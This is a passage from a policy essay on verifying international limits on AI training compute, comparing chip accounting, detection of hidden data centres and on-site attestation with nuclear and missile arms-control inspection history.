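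Secrets could leak through inspectors. In 2004 Brazil put walls and coverings around equipment at its Resende enrichment plant to protect commercial secrets, and Brazil and the IAEA took months to agree on access. An AI company would have more reason to worry, because a spy who copied the weights would have the finished product, while one who saw a centrifuge would still have to build it.

### Where chips are easier to count than plutonium

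Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one important respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. The IAEA distinguishes bulk material, such as powders and liquids, from items, such as fuel assemblies. It expects some discrepancy when it measures bulk material, but a count of items should match the records exactly, and it investigates any difference.

The time goals for nuclear material suggest how exact a count of chips would have to be. At a practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for MIRI's ban in about three days, 1,000 would take 29 days, and 100 would take about 290 days. The draft requires states to update the register every 90 days, which is long enough for about 320 H100s to reach the threshold. If inspectors checked the count only at each update, 320 chips would be the equivalent of a significant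 quantity. A country with a million such chips would have to account for 99.97 per cent of them, which is possible for numbered objects, though it would be impossible for plutonium in a reprocessing plant.

If the parties divided the limit by three each year to keep pace with better algorithms, a significant quantity would fall to about 12 chips after three years.

Exact counting wouldn't stop every trick. The IAEA warns that a state may replace missing fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are visiting. A data centre's owner could likewise put false serial numbers on cheaper chips or move racks from one site to the next just ahead of the inspectors. To prevent this, inspectors could seal the racks, count several sites on the same day and run a short test on each chip to confirm it was genuine.

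Chips are also easier to track because so few factories make advanced ones. Iraq assembled enrichment equipment in secret, but a secret factory for leading AI chips would need machines that only a handful of companies make. Even if the known factories were monitored, as MIRI's draft requires, inspectors would still have to find the chips sold earlier. Those chips matter less as they wear out, whereas plutonium kept in a vault remains usable for decades.

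Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100, with its share of servers and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 would use about 28 megawatts, enough for a small town, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from above. A cluster of 320 would use about 450 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket, and could sit in an ordinary commercial building.

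Harack, Trager and colleagues accept in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers may learn to train large models across many small sites. They still think compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to control because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects. They think states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think verification could eventually work, but they limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would not cover a hidden cluster of 320 chips.

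## The test-ban and missile treaties: how much inspection states accepted

A government can refuse an inspection that would settle a dispute, as North Korea did in 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about such inspections for most of the Cold War. In 1963 they failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because they couldn't settle whether foreign inspectors would visit the Soviet Union three or seven times a year. Yet in 1987 they signed a missile treaty that let each side station inspectors permanently at a factory gate in the other's country.

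### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. In the early 1960s, seismographs picked up both, but scientists could not always tell them apart without sending someone to the site.

American and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a network of 170 monitoring posts. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the experts expected it to detect 90 per cent of underground tests of at least five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts then announced that new data made tests much harder to distinguish from earthquakes. They had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, but their work was so secret that the mistake took years to emerge.

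The United States first asked for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained how he had applied this formula as chief American negotiator. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, and 100 events would mean 20 inspections. Better instruments allowed Dean to suggest eight to ten. By April 1963 the request was down to seven, according to a letter from President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

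Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections and apparently believed that the Americans had already agreed. He wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept what he took to be Dean's offer of two to four. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says that Dean denied making such an offer and pointed out that no interpreter had been present at the conversations.

Neither side's number would have given much certainty. Suppose that the Soviet Union had 60 unidentified events in a year, that some of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which events to visit at random and always recognised a test when they reached one. Their chance of catching at least one test would have been:

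| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 17% | 61% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

Real inspectors could have improved these odds by using intelligence to choose where to go, though they might have reached the right place and found nothing. Dean also argued that inspectors would never want to use their last visit, so a quota of two or three would amount to only one.

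American officials knew that they could miss some tests. In 1959 the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, told colleagues that President Dwight Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". The head of the Atomic Energy Commission objected that this was a new idea, and other officials replied that nobody had ever expected perfection. The Kennedy administration later thought that eight to ten inspections would deter cheating, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged the world more dangerous without a treaty than with an imperfect one. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, which had to approve any treaty, wanted an ironclad system.

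Khrushchev worried about what else the inspectors would see. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy to the final talks, reported that Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev said it would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away. Khrushchev explained more specifically in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

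The three governments therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could monitor one another from outside. They signed the treaty in August 1963 and went on testing underground.

### Watching missiles leave a factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but many of the banned missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night.

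*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) traces how the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants with secrets about radar and stealth technology. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

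When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans narrowed their request for factory access to a single plant. They designed a sensor for its exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, which fits Vaynman's argument in a 2026 book that domestic political change can make arms control possible.

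American inspectors kept watch at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk until 2001, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The banned SS-20 was hard to distinguish from the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, because both had the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons given off by the plutonium in their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the reading could identify the missile without anyone opening it.

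The negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but a few concealed missiles would have made little difference between two countries that each had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads.

When it later concluded that Russia was cheating, the United States responded slowly and mostly through diplomacy. It publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, spent years arguing about it, restricted trade with companies it held responsible, and left the treaty in 2019.

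### Why access that proves compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman think such bargains are rare because the access that reassures one side can endanger the other. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden weapons also learns where its doors and guards are. The monitoring state could use that knowledge to plan an attack or to build weapons that exploit a weakness.

They put this into a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm and another watches. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating if

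[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which a cheater loses if caught, and *G* is what the cheater gains if the weapon works. The left side includes λ because success also reveals the cheating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *k* is 1, λ is 0.1, *S* is 20 and *G* is 100. The watching state then has to detect at least 39 per cent of failed attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable (*G* = 200), the state has to detect at least 94 per cent. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive would be closer to the second case.

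Enough access could meet even the higher figure, and Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would always be possible if access revealed only whether a state was complying. But beyond a certain level of access, the watching state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or racing than by keeping the agreement. If that level were 50 per cent in the example, the states could reach an agreement on the less valuable weapon but not on the more valuable one.

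Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of air and land forces because they would have shown how short of supplies it was, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The same governments limited battleships, however, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them.

Coe and Vaynman's most serious case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that service because it had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction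 as evidence of hidden weapons.

Scholars disagree about whether better access would have prevented the war. Some argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every plausible site at far less cost than the war. They may be right about the cost, but Saddam could hardly have accepted such access while the United States was trying to remove him.

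### Missiles, microbes and data centres

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies and explains much of the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated. A technology with both problems falls into what the paper calls the "dead zone", where almost no arms agreements exist.

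The table extends their scheme to AI clusters. A limit on training would apply to civilian and military developers alike, so the distinction that matters for AI is between forbidden and permitted computing.

| Technology | Telling forbidden from permitted uses | Integration | Agreements so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Fairly easy | Low | Several |
| Nuclear technology | Hard | Low | Several, some with intensive inspections |
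| Warships and aircraft | Fairly easy | High | Some, with limited access or none |
| Biological agents | Hard | High | A ban since 1975 with no inspectorate |
| AI clusters | Easier for size, hard for what the chips compute | High | None |

A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the rest of the building may contain commercial secrets. An August 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI monitoring places data centres between fermenters and missile silos. Large clusters are hard to hide, as silos are, but one cluster may serve a chatbot company, a laboratory and an intelligence agency, and inspectors who check its workload may learn something about all three.

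The wording of the rule partly determines how hard inspection is. Inspectors could check a limit on cluster size while knowing little about what the chips were doing, but to check a limit on training they would have to distinguish training from other uses. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice between the wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors did not have to tell lorries from military vehicles. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. The compute limit in MIRI's draft is a milder rule of the same kind, because it applies whatever a run is for.

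### Better analysis also reveals more secrets

Improved technology may ease this problem, since satellites and automated analysis can replace some visits, but a War on the Rocks article argues that it can also make it worse. The article describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat checks records of chip use. AI systems that got better at finding an undeclared run in those records would also get better at finding everything else in them.

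A series of simple reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the reports might show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. An analyst could combine the reports with electricity use, job advertisements and satellite images to work out when the next model was due. The other side could also keep the data and reanalyse it years later with better tools, so a government would have to decide what to disclose without knowing what those tools could find.

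If the government disclosed less to protect itself, more doubt would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand closer inspection. The article's main claim is that progress on one of these problems can worsen another. This is plausible, but no such agreement exists to study, so the support for it comes from arms-control history and reasoning about AI.

States may accept inspection if only a narrow signal leaves the building. War on the Rocks calls this requirement filterability, meaning that the evidence of compliance has to be separable from everything else, and the inspected state has to be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. States have accepted something like this before. The sensor at Votkinsk revealed one fact about each missile, and both governments found that disclosure acceptable.

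Help Net Security points out that a model's weights have no equivalent of a neutron signature to show how the model will behave. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits capability but a weaker one to a treaty that limits compute, since inspectors would need to establish only how much training took place. Engineers have proposed devices that would report whether a cluster stayed within its limit and little else. Even a yes-or-no report can leak information through its timing. If a data centre reported at the end of each run, the dates would reveal its schedule, so reporting every Monday regardless of activity would be safer. According to War on the Rocks, it is unproven that such devices would withstand a determined state.

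A neutral inspectorate could also inspect both sides and tell each only whether the other was complying. Both would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

### What a forcible penalty would change

In both negotiations, governments were prepared to live with considerable doubt about compliance. The United States would have signed a test ban that, by the simple calculation above, gave it roughly a one-in-eight chance of catching a single secret test. The missile treaty tolerated some hidden violations. Governments could accept this because a small violation would not have changed the balance of power, and a mistaken accusation would have led to a quarrel or the end of a treaty.

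A mistaken finding does much more harm when the penalty is force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 3 points a year to a country that obeys it, and that the country has a 2 per cent chance each year of being wrongly found in violation. If the penalty is diplomatic and does 10 points of damage, the expected loss is 0.2 points a year, and the country should stay in. If the penalty is an airstrike that does 300 points of damage, the expected loss is 6 points a year, and the country would be better off outside, provided that leaving didn't expose it to the same strike. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but they note that an agreement is harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely.

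Supporters of a forcible penalty can answer that it also makes weak inspections more effective. If cheating is worth 9 points, a 10-point penalty deters it only if inspectors catch at least 90 per cent of cheaters. With a 300-point penalty, 3 per cent is enough. But the larger penalty deters only a government that believes the threat and weighs the odds this way. If inspectors caught only 3 per cent of cheaters, a government that cheated anyway would have a 97 per cent chance of escaping notice, and one undetected attempt might be enough to build a superintelligence.

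The parties could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before anyone used force, but inspectors would then need closer access to chips, workloads and staff. In 1963 an ambiguous tremor would have justified a visit, and an unnecessary visit would have done little harm. A government deciding whether to bomb a data centre would want far more than a one-in-eight sample. The host would also be much more likely to refuse, because the inspectors' findings could be used to target an attack.

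In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that fears an attack can protect itself by shutting inspectors out first. A country that had obeyed the training limits might do this in a crisis, and its rival would have to decide whether the country was hiding its defences or a prohibited run.

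## Finding an undeclared data centre

A government that can't send inspectors into a rival's territory has to look for hidden data centres from outside. It can follow chips from the seller, study satellite and infrared images, compare electricity records, watch building sites, trace payments and listen to people who have worked on the project. These methods work well on the largest sites but badly on small ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to work out how small a site has to be before the methods stop working.

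Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be supervised. This requires monitoring declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, because the other two tasks involve chips already known to exist. Yet the eight proposals they reviewed focus most on monitoring declared chips.

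### Tracing the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains how outsiders can estimate the world's stock of AI chips from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 20.2 million chips have been produced, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, counted as one group, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

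The unit appears to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Inspectors would count physical chips, and one of Google's recent chips does the work of about 2.3 H100s.

The figure of a million is also very uncertain. Epoch AI puts Google's own chips alone at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the million that might be missing. Measurement error could therefore hide a large loss, as it can with plutonium in a reprocessing plant. If 320 H100s are enough to reach the draft treaty's limit between two updates of the register, a million would make about 3,000 such clusters. A treaty inspectorate could count chips much more accurately than Epoch AI, because it would have sellers' order books and serial numbers.

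Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, because American companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track location. In a separate project, Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips, or 3 million H100-equivalents. That project looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

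Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its total for China, and cites an estimate that more than 100,000 smuggled Nvidia A100s and H100s arrived there in 2024. Since it generally counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, its world total probably includes many of these but attributes them to other owners. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators to follow. He adds that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty begins, or refuse to let anyone count the chips at military sites.

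Gaps in the records could hide more chips in the United States than in China. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 9 per cent of China's recorded stock but less than 1 per cent of the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest American owners hold. Chinese officials might therefore trust an American declaration even less than American officials would trust a Chinese one.

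New chips are easier to track. Only three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could compare memory shipments with the number of chips declared. Baker and colleagues would also use the records of companies that supply other specialised equipment. Chips can arrive weeks or months before they are first used, so a suspicious order could give some warning.

### Cooling, heat and electricity

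Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment is the best sign of a data centre from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with tall cooling towers is therefore unusual, though at that rate a million small buildings would still include 30,000 with cooling towers.

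A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary commercial air conditioning. An image classifier tested on known data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

Infrared images can show that a building is giving off heat, which means its equipment is probably running. Older satellites show little detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the resolution of Landsat 8's thermal images as 100 metres, so one pixel covers five times the floor area of the 10,000-chip building. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 metres.

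The construction of a data centre is often easier to see than its operation. Teague and colleagues considered a site with 100,000 H100s on the seabed and concluded that satellites would probably miss its heat, but that observers could watch the shipyards and cable-laying ships needed to build it. They think a state would be more likely to build on land. There, satellite images can also be used to check building permits and company statements, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends.

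Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and hospitals have similar loads. The number of candidates also grows quickly as the load being searched for gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. A team visiting one site a day would need between one and four years to see them all. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, which would take the same team 27 to 82 years. A hidden site might not be on the list of sites to visit.

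The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for sites that nobody has tried to hide, by number of H100-equivalents.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Use of the country's airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | The power company's help | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

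They expect all three methods to work only partly at 100,000, and to fail at 10,000 or fewer, if the owner actively conceals the site. Satellites are the only one of the three methods that a government can use without help from the country it suspects. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

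Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The boundary at 10,000 is based largely on the one image classifier, and a test with four small sites provides little evidence about the smallest detectable size. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

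### How long a hidden run would take

Governments also need to find a site early enough to act. The times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum, and that all the chips work on the same run without interruption. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
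|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 290 days | 79 years |

For the largest site, the calculation is 10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25,000 seconds. Real runs are interrupted more often than this simple calculation suggests. Teague and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Larger clusters also tend to lose more time to faults and communication. Newer chips would shorten all the times. Estimates of the power used by 100,000 H100s range from about 100 to 150 megawatts.

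A site with 1,000 H100s takes about as long to reach the draft treaty's limit as the IAEA allows its inspectors to detect missing plutonium. That is enough time to arrange a visit, but the rival may not know which building to visit. A site with 100,000 H100s is much easier to find, but it could pass the limit within hours. Even if the treaty's council approved an inspection the moment the run began, the host would have 24 hours to open the building, by which time the run would have used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the council first spent five days asking for an explanation, the total by the time the building opened would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what analysts think GPT-4 required.

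How much this matters depends on the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, governments would have four weeks to deal with the largest site and could mostly ignore a site with 1,000 chips. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same model would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. The largest site could then train it in about a day, and the 1,000-chip site in about 107 days.

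For large sites, useful warning has to come before the chips are switched on, while builders are installing cooling equipment and receiving servers. That usually takes months, long enough to ask questions and visit the site. But an ordinary cloud company's data centre looks much the same under construction, and attacking at this stage would mean bombing a building before anyone had trained anything in it.

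### Finding the building does not show what it ran

Detecting from outside that a building's chips are running doesn't show what they are computing. The data that chips exchange during training stays on the building's internal network, and the traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect intercepted communications to provide only a weak signal. Telling training from other work generally requires access to the site or its equipment.

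If the host country has joined MIRI's draft treaty, leaving a large cluster off the register is a violation, and proof that the chips exist would justify an inspection and perhaps sanctions. A government that wanted to use force would still need evidence of what the chips were for.

Physical evidence also leaves gaps in attribution. A satellite image shows which country a building is in, and a sales record may show who first bought the chips, but neither identifies a customer who recently rented the chips.

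Showing that a country has no hidden data centres is even harder than showing that it has one. Inspectors can visit suspected sites, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking that declared data centres don't contain hidden rooms, but an inspection that finds nothing rules out only the place inspected. Barnett points out that a state that has declared all its chips still has to convince its rivals, and it may be unwilling to open its military bases to do so.

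### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally put the chips for a large training run close together because the chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Researchers have found ways for separate groups of chips to exchange much less data, so the groups can be at different sites. This weakens any rule that applies only to large sites, because each site can stay below the limit while the whole run is far above it.

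Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, less than any site the image classifier reliably detected. They think a government determined to cheat could easily afford this arrangement, even if it cost 30 per cent more than a single site.

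It is unclear how far the technique can scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups had used it to train models with up to 10 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, and warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the technique keeps improving. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated runs on sites too small to require registration and found that such runs could exceed the draft treaty's limit, though costs rose steeply for the largest ones. His estimates for the largest runs extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

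The draft already forbids this, since it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but it is hard to prove that they do. Inspectors who found one small site might see only a few machines, and the owner could deny that they were connected to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) responded to Rahman's work by announcing a stricter definition that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many sites.

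Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they had a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a 1 per cent chance for each site, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 18 per cent. Whether spreading the run out helps the cheater therefore depends on how much harder the smaller sites are to find, and on whether one discovery leads to the rest.

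Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. A chip counts towards the total wherever its owner puts it. In 2024, work other than AI used more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time in places with no AI chips, including some that hold government secrets. But tracking works best for new chips. It does little to find chips that disappeared before the count began, and the search for those soon depends on people.

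### Informants and interviews

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge in enforcing a research ban. Of the 28 measures he considers, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against covert projects, partly because research needs so few chips. He cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100s, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. People who can do frontier research are much scarcer, so governments could notice when some of them stopped publishing or changed jobs.

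People can also reveal what machines were doing. A technician may know only where a building is, but an engineer could say which model was trained there, how large the run was and who ordered it, none of which a satellite image would show.

Scher suggests paying informants and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret government project would be riskier than reporting a fraud, so Scher would extend asylum to the informant's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants. The researcher's government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence could discourage honest answers.

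Investigators with search warrants could find notes and code, since researchers usually keep records of their experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve the warrants. Financial investigators could look for unusual hiring or payments for chip rentals. Scher also mentions lie detectors, which haven't been shown to screen people reliably, and he would use the results only as a reason to investigate further.

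A government is probably more likely to hear from an informant about a large secret data centre during the year it takes to build than during the weeks it takes to train a model. Suppose that 200 people know about the site and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 63 per cent over a year but only 9 per cent during a five-week run. If 20 people know, the yearly chance is under 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in reality one arrest or defection might change everybody's willingness to talk.

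Informants can also be wrong, or lie. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his account to the UN Security Council as fact. A reward or a promise of asylum gives people a reason to report a real project, but also to make one up. Satellite images or electricity records may confirm that a building is where the informant said it was without confirming the claim about the training run.

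Human sources may become less useful as AI improves. A secret project today needs skilled researchers as well as chips. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most of the research, a project will need only the chips, and far fewer people will be able to report it.

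## Detecting forbidden training in a declared data centre

When a government declares a data centre and lets inspectors in, the inspectors know where the chips are but still have to find out what the chips are doing. MIRI's draft treaty lets a declared site keep running existing models for the public but not train large new ones. The same chips can do both, and the owner can switch them between the two with software.

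### How training differs from serving users

During inference, chips run a user's text through a finished model and produce a reply one word fragment at a time. Training starts with the same forward calculation and adds a backward one, which works out how each weight should change. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, so training on a passage takes roughly three times as much computing as running it through the model. Chips training a model together also have to stop and exchange results, typically about once a second.

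Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods for detecting these differences into six layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure power and other physical effects, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own, so that verification can still work if one layer is flawed.

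Besides finding hidden sites, inspectors must check that the declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs were lawful, and that the site ran nothing else. A cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even excellent tests of the declared jobs are of little use if nobody can account for the rest of the site's computing time.

### Certificates signed by the chip

A chip can produce evidence of the work it has done, a process called attestation. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries an approved signature and will not run software that lacks one. The approved software then logs the code, model and data that each job uses. The chip signs the log with a secret key that the owner cannot read, and an inspector checks the signature and compares the log with the owner's declaration. The system must also prevent the owner from deleting signed logs, because the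 owner could otherwise hide a forbidden job by removing its record.

Some chips have a related feature, called Confidential Computing, that lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other. An inspectorate could use it to test a company's model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the company. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

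Attestation gives inspectors the closest view of the computation, but only if the chip resists tampering by a government with physical access to it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips do. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after the sale, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

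Designers could build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh licence. Inspectors could then switch off a site that broke the rules, but a hostile government that gained control of the licences could switch off lawful sites too. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Watching or limiting the network

Separate groups of chips exchange far more data when they train one model together than when each serves its own users. A network tap copies a random sample of this traffic, and a computer that both sides trust compares it with what the declared work should have produced. A tap between server racks would miss traffic within each rack. To capture everything, engineers would have to redesign the equipment that links the chips, much of which is proprietary. The owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key,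 which could make the site less secure.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of reading it. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough for text but not for the updates that groups exchange in training. A group writing 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would need a link that carries 0.4 megabytes a second. In ordinary training, it would have to send an update for every weight at each step. For a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes, which would take more than 11 days to send over the same link.

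To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to monitor the cables but would not need to read any code. However, a group could still train a model by itself. At the practical speed used throughout these calculations, 128 H100s would reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days, and its lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models in about 23 days. The link between groups would also have to be slow enough to defeat newer training methods that exchange much less data.

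### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a declared job by repeating part of it. In a permitted training run, the owner saves the model at regular intervals, together with the code and the data used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation from the saved model and checks that the result is close to the next saved model. For a chatbot, the inspector gives recorded prompts to the declared model and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The match may be only approximate, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

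Inspectors can detect widespread lying by checking a modest random sample of records. If 5 per cent of the records are false, 100 checks have a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. This assumes that repeating the recorded computation always exposes a false record. Owners can sometimes forge convincing records of work they never did, so inspectors also need tests for forgery.

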